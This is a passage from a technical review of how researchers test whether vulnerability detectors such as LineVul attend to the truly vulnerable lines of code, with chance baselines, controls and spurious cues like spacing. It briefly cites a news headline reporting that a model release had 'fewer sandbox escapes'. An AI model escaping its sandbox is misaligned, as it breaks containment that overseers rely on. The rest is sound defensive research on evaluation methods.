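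Sets of tokens can cover much more of the input. If two unrelated sets each cover a fraction q of the tokens, they overlap on about q² of them and together cover about 2q − q², so their Jaccard index is about q/(2 − q). If the labels cover 40% of the tokens, an unrelated set of the same size therefore scores about 0.25 by chance. This matters most for broad labels, such as those for potentially vulnerable statements.

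### Chance levels on BigVul

Fu and Tantithamthavorn report that labelled lines make up 2.5% of a vulnerable function at the first quartile, 7% at the median and 20% at the third quartile. The chance levels below are calculated from those shares and aren't published results.

| Share of lines labelled | Fuzzy Jaccard, every line scores 1 | Fuzzy Jaccard, uniform scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.024 |
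| 7% | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.167 |

The same uninformative scores do about seven times as well at the third quartile as at the first. The dataset's overall share of vulnerable lines, 0.88%, is the wrong baseline because it includes lines from harmless functions, which DA leaves out.

The quartiles give only a range for the average chance level. A quarter of the functions get at least 0.167 from uniform scores, another quarter at least 0.065 and another at least 0.024, so the average is at least 0.064. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.19, because a function can get at most 0.5 from the formula, when every line is labelled. Anyone with the dataset can replace this range with an exact figure by shuffling the scores in each function.

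Short functions raise the average. About one in six of BigVul's vulnerable functions has fewer than ten lines, and uniform scores give any such function with a labelled line a fuzzy Jaccard of at least 0.10.

Other measures depend even more on the number of labels. The next table gives the chance levels for a function of 60 lines.

| Labelled lines | Fuzzy Jaccard, uniform scores | Top-g Jaccard | Top-10 accuracy | Average initial false alarms |
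|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 17% | 29.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 53% | 11.2 |
| 12 | 0.167 | 0.115 | 91% | 3.7 |

The Top-10 figure for four labels comes from the probability that all four fall outside the first ten places:

$$1 - \frac{50 \times 49 \times 48 \times 47}{60 \times 59 \times 58 \times 57} = 0.53$$

In a random order, the expected number of false alarms before the first labelled line is (L − g)/(g + 1), because the g labelled lines divide the other L − g lines into g + 1 groups of equal expected size. For four labelled lines out of 60, the mean is 56/5 = 11.2, but the median is only 9 because the first labelled line occasionally comes very late and raises the mean. A published median should therefore be compared with the median for random order.

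Fu and Tantithamthavorn compared attention with five other scoring methods and the static analyser CppCheck, but not with random order. The five other methods had Top-10 accuracies of 52% to 58%, close to the 53% for random order in the four-label example. The comparison can't rule out that these methods were uninformative, but the similar accuracies don't show that they were, because the tested functions vary in length and number of labels.

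Measures over a whole test set need a different control. Someone reading lines in random order has to read 20% of them to find 20% of the vulnerable ones. But LineVul sorts functions before it sorts lines, so a fairer control keeps its order of functions and shuffles only the lines within each one. Suppose the detector ranks all vulnerable functions first and 7% of their lines are labelled. Random order within functions would then find 20% of the vulnerable lines after about 2.5% of the code. Most of the improvement from 20% to 2.5% comes from detecting the right functions rather than from the line scores.

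### Random lines inside vulnerable functions

Ganz and colleagues included random lines from vulnerable functions in their fuzzing experiments, which separates choosing the right lines from finding the right function. They also included two static analysers, CppCheck and Flawfinder. Flawfinder searches the text for functions such as `strcpy` and sorts the matches by risk.

One of their measures is how quickly the share of program paths that end in a crash grows during fuzzing. They fitted a logarithmic curve to each run, and a higher slope means faster growth.

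| Source of the lines | Libming | Libxml2 | Giflib |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 2.12 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| VulDeeLocator | 2.10 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| CppCheck | 1.54 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Flawfinder | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Random | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

LineVul's lines did far better than random ones on Giflib, slightly better on Libming and slightly worse on Libxml2. The large advantage on Giflib comes from only eight vulnerable versions, compared with 69 for Libming and 65 for Libxml2. A single average over the three programs would hide both the differences in results and the small Giflib sample.

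Flawfinder beat random lines only on Giflib, but in one Libxml2 function that crashes at a `memcpy` on line 31, it flagged only that line, while LineVul highlighted lines 14, 23 and 31. Flawfinder's explanation pointed to a variable that wasn't the problem. A simple text search like Flawfinder's can therefore match a label perfectly without analyzing the flaw.

### Controls stronger than random order

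Beating random order shows only that the scores contain some information about where the labels are. That information may have nothing to do with the flaw. Other controls test specific explanations for the overlap:

| Control | What it means if the detector does no better |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the line | Line length could explain the overlap |
| Position of the line | A preference for certain parts of a function could explain it |
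| Presence of a risky call | Names such as `memcpy` could explain it |
| The same model before fine-tuning | The overlap doesn't depend on vulnerability training |
| A model trained on shuffled labels | Training on meaningless labels works just as well |
| The fixed version of the function | The scores respond to the line, whether or not the flaw is there |

Line length can be a strong control. In `parse_record`, the six-line function with an unchecked `memcpy` on line 4, the lines have 12, 6, 8, 11, 8 and 1 tokens if each name, number and symbol counts as one. Dividing these counts by 12 gives scores that have a fuzzy Jaccard of 0.23 with the label {4}. Shuffling the scores gives 0.16 on average. The token counts therefore score almost 50% higher than chance, although they contain no information about the missing check.

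*Code-line-level Bugginess Identification* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recommends comparing every new method for finding buggy lines with GLANCE, a simple baseline that favours control statements and complex lines. The paper is about bugs in general, but the advice applies equally well to security flaws.

The position control divides each training function into tenths and scores each test line by how often training lines in the same tenth are labelled vulnerable. The control for risky calls can score a line 1 if it contains a name from a fixed list and 0 otherwise. A small model that combines length, position and risky calls, trained on separate functions, is also useful because a detector might beat each feature alone but not all three together.

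The control before fine-tuning is easy to run with attention, because a pretrained CodeBERT already produces attention weights. It is especially relevant to first-layer scores, because fine-tuning usually makes small changes to the model's parameters and the first layer may rank lines in much the same way before and after. Gradient methods need an output to explain, and a pretrained model doesn't yet have one for "vulnerable". An untrained final layer can provide one, but the result should be averaged over several random initializations of that layer.

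As a related control, Fu and Tantithamthavorn trained a version of LineVul without pretraining, and F1 for detecting vulnerable functions fell from 0.91 to 0.80. They didn't run this control on the line rankings, so it doesn't show whether pretraining also accounts for those.

With shuffled labels, the model still trains on the same code and the same number of "vulnerable" examples, but the labels are no longer related to the functions. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) used shuffling to test a detector that also learns to predict the type of weakness. Three measures of detection were statistically indistinguishable between shuffled and true weakness types, so if the extra task helps at all, the meaning of its labels may not be the reason. This control tested detection for whole functions, but the same design works for line scores if the "vulnerable" labels are shuffled instead.

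About 6% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, so a model trained on the shuffled labels will probably give most new functions a probability near 0.06 and flag almost none. Its DA would then be close to zero because of the rule for missed functions, and the real detector would get a higher DA even if its line scores were no better. Scoring the lines in every vulnerable function for both models, whatever they predict, avoids this problem.

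The fixed version is the most direct test of whether the flaw itself matters, but the line scores have to be read together with the predictions. Suppose `memcpy` gets 40% of the total score in `parse_record` and 38% after a developer adds the missing length check. If the predicted probability also stays near 0.92, the detector is probably reacting to the call. If the probability falls to 0.15, the detector may have used both the copy and the check, and a high score for `memcpy` is reasonable in both versions.

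This control suits labels that mark the unsafe operation, because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, that operation occurs in both the vulnerable and the fixed version. It works less well with BigVul, which labels the lines that the fix changed, so the fixed version has no identical line to compare.

### How to report the comparison

1. **Compare within each function.** Calculate the overlap with the detector's scores and with the control's scores, and subtract. For random order, use the average of about 1,000 shuffles. A short function then can't favour the detector merely because its chance level is high.
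2. **Treat missed functions the same way.** If the detector gets an automatic zero for a function, the control should too. Otherwise, the difference partly measures how many functions the detector finds. Also report the result for flagged functions alone.
3. **Give a bootstrap interval for the average difference.** Draw functions with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, average their differences, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.
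4. **Keep related functions together.** One security fix can change several functions in similar ways, so it's safer to draw whole commits or projects than single functions.
5. **Separate the results by function length.** Reasonable groups are under 10 lines, 10 to 30, 31 to 100 and over 100. Report the number of functions and the chance level for each.
6. **Report truncated functions apart.** Shuffle only the lines that the detector read, and leave the rest at zero.

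Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 1,055 functions, the interval would extend about 0.009 on either side of the average, which is narrow enough to detect a true advantage of 0.02 but not one of 0.005. If those functions came from only 300 commits, and functions from the same commit always had the same difference, the interval would extend about 0.017 on either side.

Le and Huynh follow the same principle in a study of written explanations. Two people rated explanations of 50 vulnerable functions under four conditions, which gave 200 ratings per person. Le and Huynh based their intervals on the 50 functions because four ratings of the same function aren't independent.

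Kalouptsoglou and colleagues trained their models with ten random seeds and compared LocVul with attention using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the ten pairs of averages. The p-value was 0.00098 for all five accuracy measures. This is 1/1,024, the lowest value a one-sided test on ten pairs can give, so LocVul did better on every measure with every seed. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but it doesn't show how much the advantage varies between functions.

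Removing functions can also change a result before any control is applied. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues removed vulnerable functions without line labels, and attention reached a Top-10 accuracy of 71.4%, compared with the 65% originally reported for LineVul. They attribute the difference mainly to the removal. Removing about 9% of the functions would be enough to explain it, because a function without line labels always fails the test. The chance level rises in the same proportion, so the accuracy and the chance level have to be calculated on the same set of functions.

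Shuffling scores across all the lines of a truncated function can make uninformative scores look good. Suppose a function has 100 lines, the detector reads the first 50, and the two labelled lines are among them. Scores that average 0.5 on the lines it read and 0 on the others give a fuzzy Jaccard of about 0.04. Shuffling them across all 100 lines gives about 0.02, so the detector appears to do twice as well as chance. If the labelled lines are past the cut-off, the detector instead appears to do worse than chance because of its input limit.

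This could affect many labels, since Al Debeyan and colleagues report that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines are beyond the 512-token limit. LineVul can't score lines beyond that limit, so this figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that LineVul's positive lines included 62% of the labelled ones. The 62% might be an average over functions, in which case a short function with one labelled line would count as much as a long one with thirty.

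## What comparisons on fine-tuned vulnerability detectors found

Between 2022 and 2026, five groups of researchers fine-tuned vulnerability detectors and compared the highest-scoring code with the code known to be vulnerable. Uninformative scores could have produced most of the overlaps they found, so those overlaps don't show whether the detectors relied on the flaws or ignored them. The clearest exceptions are LineVul's ranking of lines and the attention that some networks gave to repaired statements in synthetic code. The best evidence that a detector relied on a spurious cue comes from other experiments, in which removing spaces cut its F1 by more than half.

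### Finding a labelled line early

In 2022, Fu and Tantithamthavorn used attention to rank the lines of each vulnerable BigVul function that LineVul had correctly flagged. They also ranked the lines with five other attribution methods (integrated gradients, saliency, DeepLift and two versions of SHAP) and ran the static analyser CppCheck. The last two rows of the table apply to the whole test set.

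| Measure | Attention | Five other methods | CppCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a labelled line in the top ten | 65% | 52–58% | 15% |
| Median false alarms before the first labelled line | 1 | 3–4 | – |
| Code to read to find 20% of vulnerable lines | 0.75% | 1.06–1.60% | 13% |
| Vulnerable lines in the first 1% of code | 24% | 13–19% | 4% |

Ranking lines at random would also put a labelled line in the top ten for many functions. If a share s of a function's lines are labelled, the probability that ten random lines include a labelled one is at least 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰. For BigVul's quartile shares of 2.5%, 7% and 20%, this gives 22%, 52% and 89%. A quarter of the functions have shares between the first quartile and the median, a quarter between the median and the third quartile, and a quarter above the third quartile, so the average probability across all functions is at least 41%.

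If the flagged functions resemble the rest of the dataset, attention therefore outperformed random order by at most 24 percentage points. The other five methods may have done little or no better than random order.

The median of one false alarm is stronger evidence, because it means that at least half of the functions had a labelled line among the first two ranked. Random order would achieve this in at most about 40% of functions, even if it succeeded in every function in the most heavily labelled quarter. LineVul's attention therefore contains information about where the labelled lines are. The same calculation gives a limit of 54% for three false alarms, so it can't distinguish the other methods from random order.

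LineVul's attention scores may identify vulnerable lines only through line length, because summing attention over the tokens in a line favours long lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn didn't compare LineVul with a ranking of lines by token count, which would have tested this.

### Source and sink statements in synthetic programs

Yan and colleagues, also in 2022, trained four networks with attention on Juliet+, their collection of synthetic Java programs. HAN, SAN and BLSTM-att process a program's statements in order, while R-GCN-att processes a graph of how data moves between statements. The researchers trained each network ten times and averaged the results.

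All four networks had an F1 above 95%. The first table shows how often the repaired statement ranked near the top in programs without a flaw. The last row gives the rate for random order in a program of 16 statements, the average length Yan and colleagues report. The random rate for the top 30% is a range because it depends on rounding.

| Network | F1 | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
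| HAN | 98.3% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 55.7% | 73.3% |
| SAN | 97.7% | 20.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| BLSTM-att | 96.9% | 9.5% | 27.2% | 25.0% | 40.5% |
| R-GCN-att | 95.1% | 56.6% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 86.3% |
| Random order | – | 6% | 19% | 25–31% | 50% |

R-GCN-att gave its highest attention to the repaired statement in more than half of the programs, about nine times as often as random ordering ranked that statement first. Some of that difference may come from short programs, where the repaired statement is more easily ranked first or in the top three, but the model's top-50% result is also far above chance. HAN and SAN also did better than random ordering.

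BLSTM-att classified programs almost perfectly, but it ranked the repaired statement in the top half by attention only 40.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random order. The test set had roughly 3,500 programs without a flaw, so chance can't explain a gap of nearly ten points.

Results on the vulnerable programs were much weaker. Each of these programs has two labelled statements, the source of a dangerous value and the sink that uses it. Yan and colleagues report an average of one labelled statement per eight, which could mean two labels among 16 statements or two among eight. The next table therefore gives the chance level for each reading.

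| Network | Either in top 1 | Either in top 3 | Either in top 30% | Either in top 50% | Average rank in top 30% | Average rank in top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 24.1% | 51.8% | 61.4% | 87.3% | 10.2% | 46.4% |
| SAN | 28.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% | 81.4% | 5.9% | 39.9% |
| BLSTM-att | 17.8% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 79.7% | 5.3% | 38.3% |
| R-GCN-att | 29.0% | 58.4% | 63.2% | 82.7% | 18.4% | 53.7% |
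| Random, 16 statements | 13% | 35% | 45–54% | 77% | 13–17% | 47% |
| Random, 8 statements | 25% | 64% | 46–64% | 79% | 7–21% | 43% |

At least one of two randomly chosen statements would rank in the top half 77% to 79% of the time, so a figure such as 87% for "either in the top half" is only 8 to 10 percentage points above chance. If the programs had eight statements, all four networks did worse than random order on the top-3 measure. The average rank of source and sink tests whether a network attended to both. Only R-GCN-att placed that average in the top half more often than chance for both eight and 16 statements. HAN's 46.4% is above the chance level for eight statements but just below the one for 16.

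Yan and colleagues conclude that the networks can learn vulnerable patterns "to a certain extent", though the results support this better for repairs than for flaws. They also examined five types of flaw separately, and R-GCN-att ranked the source higher than the sink in each. They suggest that repairing a source changes more lines and so gives the network more contrast to learn from. In their overflow example, the sink's text is identical in the flawed program and both repairs, so a network gains little by attending to it.

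### Overlap with risky statements and analyser paths

In 2023, Steenhoek and colleagues moved from synthetic programs to real C and C++ code. They fine-tuned four models (CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5) on each of four datasets, which gave 16 detectors. In each program, they selected as many high-scoring tokens as there were labelled ones and calculated the Jaccard index between the two sets.

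They scored the tokens in three ways. The first used four attribution methods and averaged their overlaps. The second used attention weights directly. The third used the weights to build an interaction matrix, which estimates, for each token, which other token is likely to receive attention next.

With potentially vulnerable statements (PVS) as labels, the median overlap was 10% to 20% for the attribution methods and for attention, and at most about 10% for the interaction matrix. With the paths reported by the static analyser Infer as labels, the median was 5% or less for the attribution methods. Steenhoek and colleagues conclude that the detectors relied only weakly on risky statements and did not use the paths at all.

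The study has no random baseline and doesn't report the share of tokens that the labels cover, which is needed to calculate one. Two unrelated sets have a Jaccard index of 10% if each covers 18% of the tokens, and 20% if each covers 33%. PVS could easily cover that much, since vulnerable BigVul functions contain 146 PVS on average and the detectors processed at most 512 tokens. The reported medians could therefore be at or below chance level.

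The same uncertainty applies to the paths. Two unrelated sets would overlap by 5% if each covered about 10% of the tokens. If the paths cover much less than that, a 5% overlap could be above chance despite being low.

Many BigVul programs had zero overlap with the PVS, which Steenhoek and colleagues take as a sign of spurious features. But when few tokens are labeled, the overlap is often zero by chance. If three of 200 tokens are labeled, three tokens picked at random miss all of them about 96% of the time.

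A detector that focuses on common kinds of code could also produce some overlap without recognizing the flaw. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applied explanation tools to detectors trained on MegaVul, a newer dataset. The detectors focused mainly on function calls and on field expressions such as `ptr->field`. Every pointer field access is a PVS, and so are many calls, whether or not they are dangerous in that function.

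### Comment lines with positive scores

In 2025, Al Debeyan and colleagues looked for spurious cues in the scores. In 39% of the vulnerable functions that LineVul flagged, integrated gradients gave at least one comment line a positive total score. A comment can't cause a flaw, so they treated these scores as evidence of bias in the dataset.

The 39% is hard to interpret because a positive total can be tiny, and a function with more comments is more likely to have at least one with a positive total. Comparing the average scores of comment lines and other lines would give better evidence. Masking the comments and measuring the change in the predicted probability would test their influence directly.

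The study also found that only 62% of the vulnerable lines had positive totals, and concluded that 38% of predictions ignored those lines. This conclusion confuses lines with functions. If three of a function's four vulnerable lines had positive totals, the study would count one line as missed, but the prediction could still depend on the flaw. The published figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 43% for predictions based on bias and the conclusion gives 57% for the lines that LineVul used, while the results section gives 38% and 62%.

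Al Debeyan and colleagues then retrained LineVul on their cleaned version of BigVul, which has no comments and includes the fixed versions of functions as harmless examples. F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of labelled lines with positive totals rose from 62% to 68%.

If comments had been an important shortcut, removing them should have made the task harder. Shorter functions may explain part of the improvement, because more of their code fits within the 512-token limit. In the same study, replacing CodeBERT with LongCoder, a model that can process longer inputs, raised recall from 0.88 to 0.93 on the original data but gave no improvement on the cleaned data. The rise from 62% to 68% may also have happened because the cleaning removed labelled lines that were only comments.

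### Detection Alignment barely changes with training

Pintore and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of training data. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small on each of BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul, then tested the nine resulting detectors on BigVul. They excluded LineVul trained on PrimeVul because its F1 was below 0.01. The table shows average Detection Alignment (DA), the fuzzy Jaccard index between line scores and labels, for the other eight.

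| Training data | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
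| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a flaw drove most of the correct predictions. Unlabelled lines probably received most of the relevance, but they would also receive most of it if the scores were random, because they make up most of a typical function. Uniform random scores would average between 0.064 and 0.19 on BigVul, before counting any zeros for missed functions. The results for training on BigVul and Devign all fall within that range, at 0.08 to 0.14.

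The Devign-trained detectors are a rough control because they seem to have learned almost nothing useful about BigVul. Their F1 scores are close to the 0.11 that a detector would get by flagging every function. Yet their first-layer DA is about the same as that of the BigVul-trained detectors.

The vulnerable functions that LineVul missed explain little of this. LineVul originally found 86% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. If the BigVul-trained version found the same share here, its first-layer average on those functions would be 0.14, compared with 0.13 for the Devign-trained version. With AttnLRP the figures would be 0.10 and 0.12, and with integrated gradients both would be 0.11. Either LineVul's high F1 depends little on the labelled lines, or DA is too coarse to show the difference.

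The results for PrimeVul are probably near zero because every function a detector misses is automatically scored zero. Some of the misses may be correct answers, because PrimeVul's labels are stricter than BigVul's.

Even so, the CodeBERT row is hard to believe. An average of 0.0000433 over 1,055 functions means a total of 0.046. But an F1 of 0.17 requires at least 95 correctly flagged functions, so their average DA would be below 0.0005. Truncation could produce a zero for some of these functions, but it is unlikely to do so for nearly all of them.

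The total would instead be consistent with a detector that found only one vulnerable function, and such a detector's F1 couldn't exceed 0.002. The F1 and DA figures may have come from different versions of the model. The preprint and the journal article give the same values, so correcting them would require rerunning the code.

### Whether better detectors align better

Steenhoek and colleagues report that better-performing detectors overlapped more with the PVS. They compared each model across datasets and found that a higher F1 usually went with a higher median overlap. But F1 also depends on how common vulnerable functions are. If a share p of functions are vulnerable, a detector that flags every function gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p).

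| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | F1 of the four detectors | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 53% | 57–68% | 70% |
| Devign | 46% | 54–59% | 63% |
| ReVeal | 10% | 41–43% | 18% |
| BigVul | 6% | 39–41% | 11% |

The last column assumes that each test set has the same share of vulnerable functions as its full dataset. On D2A and Devign, where the detectors seem to perform best, all of them score below a rule that flags every function. On ReVeal and BigVul, they score far above it. Compared with this rule, the detectors with more overlap performed worse.

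The number of labels could also explain part of the pattern. Steenhoek and colleagues apparently measured overlap on harmless functions too, since their only stated condition was that a program contain a PVS or a path. Weighting their counts by the share of vulnerable functions gives about 111 PVS per program in D2A and 94 in Devign, against 56 in BigVul and 33 in ReVeal. If the labels cover more of each program in D2A and Devign, even random tokens will overlap with them more. The label counts don't explain why BigVul had less overlap than ReVeal.

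Pintore and colleagues found the opposite tendency, a Spearman rank correlation of about −0.61 between F1 and DA, but it wasn't statistically significant. The printed results for the eight detectors don't reproduce that figure. They give correlations of −0.31 for first-layer attention, +0.45 for last-layer attention, −0.55 for AttnLRP and −0.45 for integrated gradients, so even the sign depends on how the lines are scored.

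The rule for missed functions also affects these correlations. The Devign-trained detectors have the lowest F1 scores but probably flag almost everything, so they get few automatic zeros. The PrimeVul-trained detectors have somewhat higher F1 scores and many zeros. Both effects lower the correlation without any change in where the scores fall.

In the study by Yan and colleagues, R-GCN-att had the lowest of the four F1 scores and the best results on nearly every attention measure. The comparison has the advantage of using a single dataset, but the F1 scores differ by only about three points.

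None of these studies settles the question. A fairer test would be to train versions of one model on different amounts of the same data, so that F1 varies while the test functions stay the same. The overlap between attention and vulnerable lines, measured above chance, could then be compared on the functions that every version detects.

### Why CodeBERT scores 0.91 or 0.40 on BigVul

LineVul is built on CodeBERT, yet Pintore and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 for LineVul and 0.40 for CodeBERT after training both on BigVul. A gap this large between two versions of the same pretrained model suggests that the researchers prepared the text differently for each.

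The most direct evidence comes from *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024), in which Yin, Ni and Wang found the problem by accident. Their LineVul reached an F1 of only 0.27, compared with the published 0.91. They reran it on the original data and got 0.90, then tested each step of their own text cleaning, retraining the model each time.

| Change to the text | LineVul F1 | UniXcoder F1 |
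|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Remove empty lines | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Remove comments | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Remove spaces at the start and end of lines | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Removing the spaces lowered LineVul's precision from 0.95 to 0.45 and its recall from 0.86 to 0.37, even though these spaces almost never affect what C and C++ code does. The drop can't come from testing the model on unfamiliar text, because Yin and colleagues had trained the model on text without the spaces.

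Other results fit the same explanation. Steenhoek and colleagues put a single space between all tokens, and their four models scored between 0.39 and 0.41 on BigVul. Their version of LineVul got 0.39.

Pintore and colleagues don't describe how they handled spacing. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that the usual preparation for CodeBERT strips out tabs, newlines and extra spaces. If Pintore and colleagues used this preparation for CodeBERT but not for LineVul, that would explain the gap in their table.

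An experiment in the original LineVul paper may show the same effect. When Fu and Tantithamthavorn replaced the tokenizer with one that keeps words whole, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.42. Removing the pretraining instead lowered F1 only to 0.80. They attribute the larger drop to the loss of word pieces, which help a model with unusual names. But whole-word tokenizers often discard spacing, and if theirs did, the drop may have little to do with names.

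| Source | Model | Spacing | F1 on BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Tantithamthavorn | LineVul | Original | 0.91 |
| Yin and colleagues | LineVul | Original | 0.90 |
| Yin and colleagues | LineVul | No spaces at line ends or starts | 0.40 |
| Steenhoek and colleagues | LineVul | One space between tokens | 0.39 |
| Steenhoek and colleagues | CodeBERT | One space between tokens | 0.41 |
| Pintore and colleagues | LineVul | Not stated | 0.91 |
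| Pintore and colleagues | CodeBERT | Not stated | 0.40 |

Spacing could legitimately help a detector, since indentation shows which statements belong to a loop or a condition. But braces usually show this too, and the drop from 0.90 to 0.40 seems too large for the loss of this information to be the main reason. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, removing newlines lowered the performance of another code model, PDBERT, by only about 6.9%.

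A more likely explanation is that vulnerable and harmless functions in BigVul have different spacing, perhaps because the dataset's builders extracted them in different ways. None of these experiments shows that difference directly. Spacing also doesn't easily explain why the word-count classifier in the study by Risse and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul. Unless its counts included spacing, BigVul must contain another strong cue that the fine-tuned models in the table did not use.

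Two simple experiments could settle whether LineVul relies on spacing. One would train a classifier only on the number of spaces and tabs at the start of each line. The other would run every function through the same code formatter and then retrain LineVul. If spacing is the cue, the first classifier should do well and the retrained LineVul's score should fall to about 0.40.

Spacing is probably not the only problem. *VulValidate* (2026) reports that LineVul's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47 at the same threshold after BigVul's labels were corrected. Roughly half of the alarms that had counted as correct were therefore for functions now labelled harmless. Those functions have no flaw for LineVul to recognise, so it must have relied on something else that correlates with the original label.

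Identifier names also affect detectors' performance. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025), changing them lowered LineVul's precision by more than 67%, but lowered that of SySeVR, an older detector, by only 6.7%. On MegaVul, Ni and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.195 for LineVul, with a precision of 0.117. Because the data and labels differ, that drop can't be attributed to any single cue.

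### How a spacing cue would affect line scores

If a detector relies on indentation, an accurate attribution method would spread the relevance over nearly every line in a function, because nearly every line begins with spaces. Summing the token scores for each line would then favour deeply indented lines, which may contain more space tokens. If flaws often occur inside loops and conditions, where code is indented further, the high-scoring lines will match some labels by coincidence.

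This affects the LineVul results most. The detectors of Fu and Tantithamthavorn and of Al Debeyan and colleagues both had F1 scores above 0.90, so they almost certainly had access to the original spacing. Removing comments left F1 at 0.96, which suggests that the cleaned dataset still contained the spacing cue.

The results in Pintore and colleagues' table point weakly in the same direction. With AttnLRP, CodeBERT has a DA of 0.114 and LineVul only 0.085, although LineVul's F1 is more than twice as high. One would expect this if LineVul relied on spacing and CodeBERT couldn't. But CodeBERT's F1 of 0.40 is consistent with finding anywhere from 25% to 100% of the vulnerable functions, so its average DA on the functions it found could be anywhere from 0.11 to about 0.45.

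A line's score means little if most of it comes from the indentation in front of the code. Researchers who repeat the comparison on BigVul should therefore report how much relevance falls on spaces, tabs and newlines before they combine tokens into lines. They should also repeat the comparison on a detector trained without the original spacing.

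## Large language models and models steered toward the labelled lines

The detectors compared so far are small by current standards. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, while large language models (LLMs) have billions and now find serious flaws in real software. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a system from the company Chainguard validated more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of them let an attacker run code without logging in. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the version released in November 2026 is better still at finding vulnerabilities.

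Results on isolated functions are weaker. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested several models on 526 functions derived from PrimeVul. GPT-5.5 reached 68.1% accuracy and an F1 of 63.0%. The study's own system, a detector trained on the code and an LLM's description of it, reached 75.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.2%. Missing context probably explains part of the gap between these results and those on whole projects.

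None of these results shows which lines a model relied on, and that is harder to measure in an LLM than in CodeBERT.

### What changes in a large decoder

Most LLMs are decoders, transformers that write text one token at a time. Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. This makes the attention a token receives a poor score, because early tokens have more positions that can attend to them. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens:

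| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| From 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| From 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Received | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so summing the attention each token receives gives early tokens higher totals. If a head spreads its attention evenly in a 1,000-token function, the first token receives about 7.5, the 500th about 0.7 and the last 0.001. Attention sinks add to the first token's total. Line scores computed this way would favour the top of every function, so it's better to use only the last token's attention weights, which the model uses to predict the next token.

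The direction of attention also affects where evidence accumulates. In `parse_record`, the function with the unchecked `memcpy`, the vectors on line 4 can include information about the length read on line 3, but those on line 3 can't include information about the copy. A later position, such as the closing brace, may hold the combined evidence and receive the attention.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it also produces many more tables of attention weights than CodeBERT, 1,024 compared with 144. For an input of 1,000 tokens, those 1,024 tables contain about half a billion weights, excluding the weights on later tokens, which are always zero. Picking the head that best matches the labels is therefore even more likely to produce a good match by chance.

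A large language model answers in generated text, so the evaluator has to choose which token to explain. If the model replies "vulnerable" at once, that token is the obvious choice. If it first writes several paragraphs of reasoning, the verdict may depend mostly on those paragraphs, so its attention to the code may be small even though the code determined the reasoning.

Much of the relevance can also go to example code in the prompt. *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection* applied a form of integrated gradients to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with labelled example functions in the prompt. Of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, 40% to 52% were in the examples and fewer than 2% were vulnerable tokens, even when the prediction was correct. The second figure is hard to interpret without a chance level. If a prompt of 2,000 tokens contained 30 vulnerable ones, an average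 of 1.5% of randomly chosen tokens would be vulnerable.

Closed models don't expose their attention weights or gradients, so Steenhoek and colleagues left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their analysis. The deletion test still works on these models because it needs only their outputs. If a model outputs "vulnerable" in 90 of 100 runs on the full function but in only 40 of 100 runs with line 4 masked, line 4 affects the result.

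### LOVA: highlighting one line at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *If LLMs Would Just Look*, used an LLM's attention to locate flaws with a method they call LOVA. The journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* (2026), reports the same headline gains. The method works as follows:

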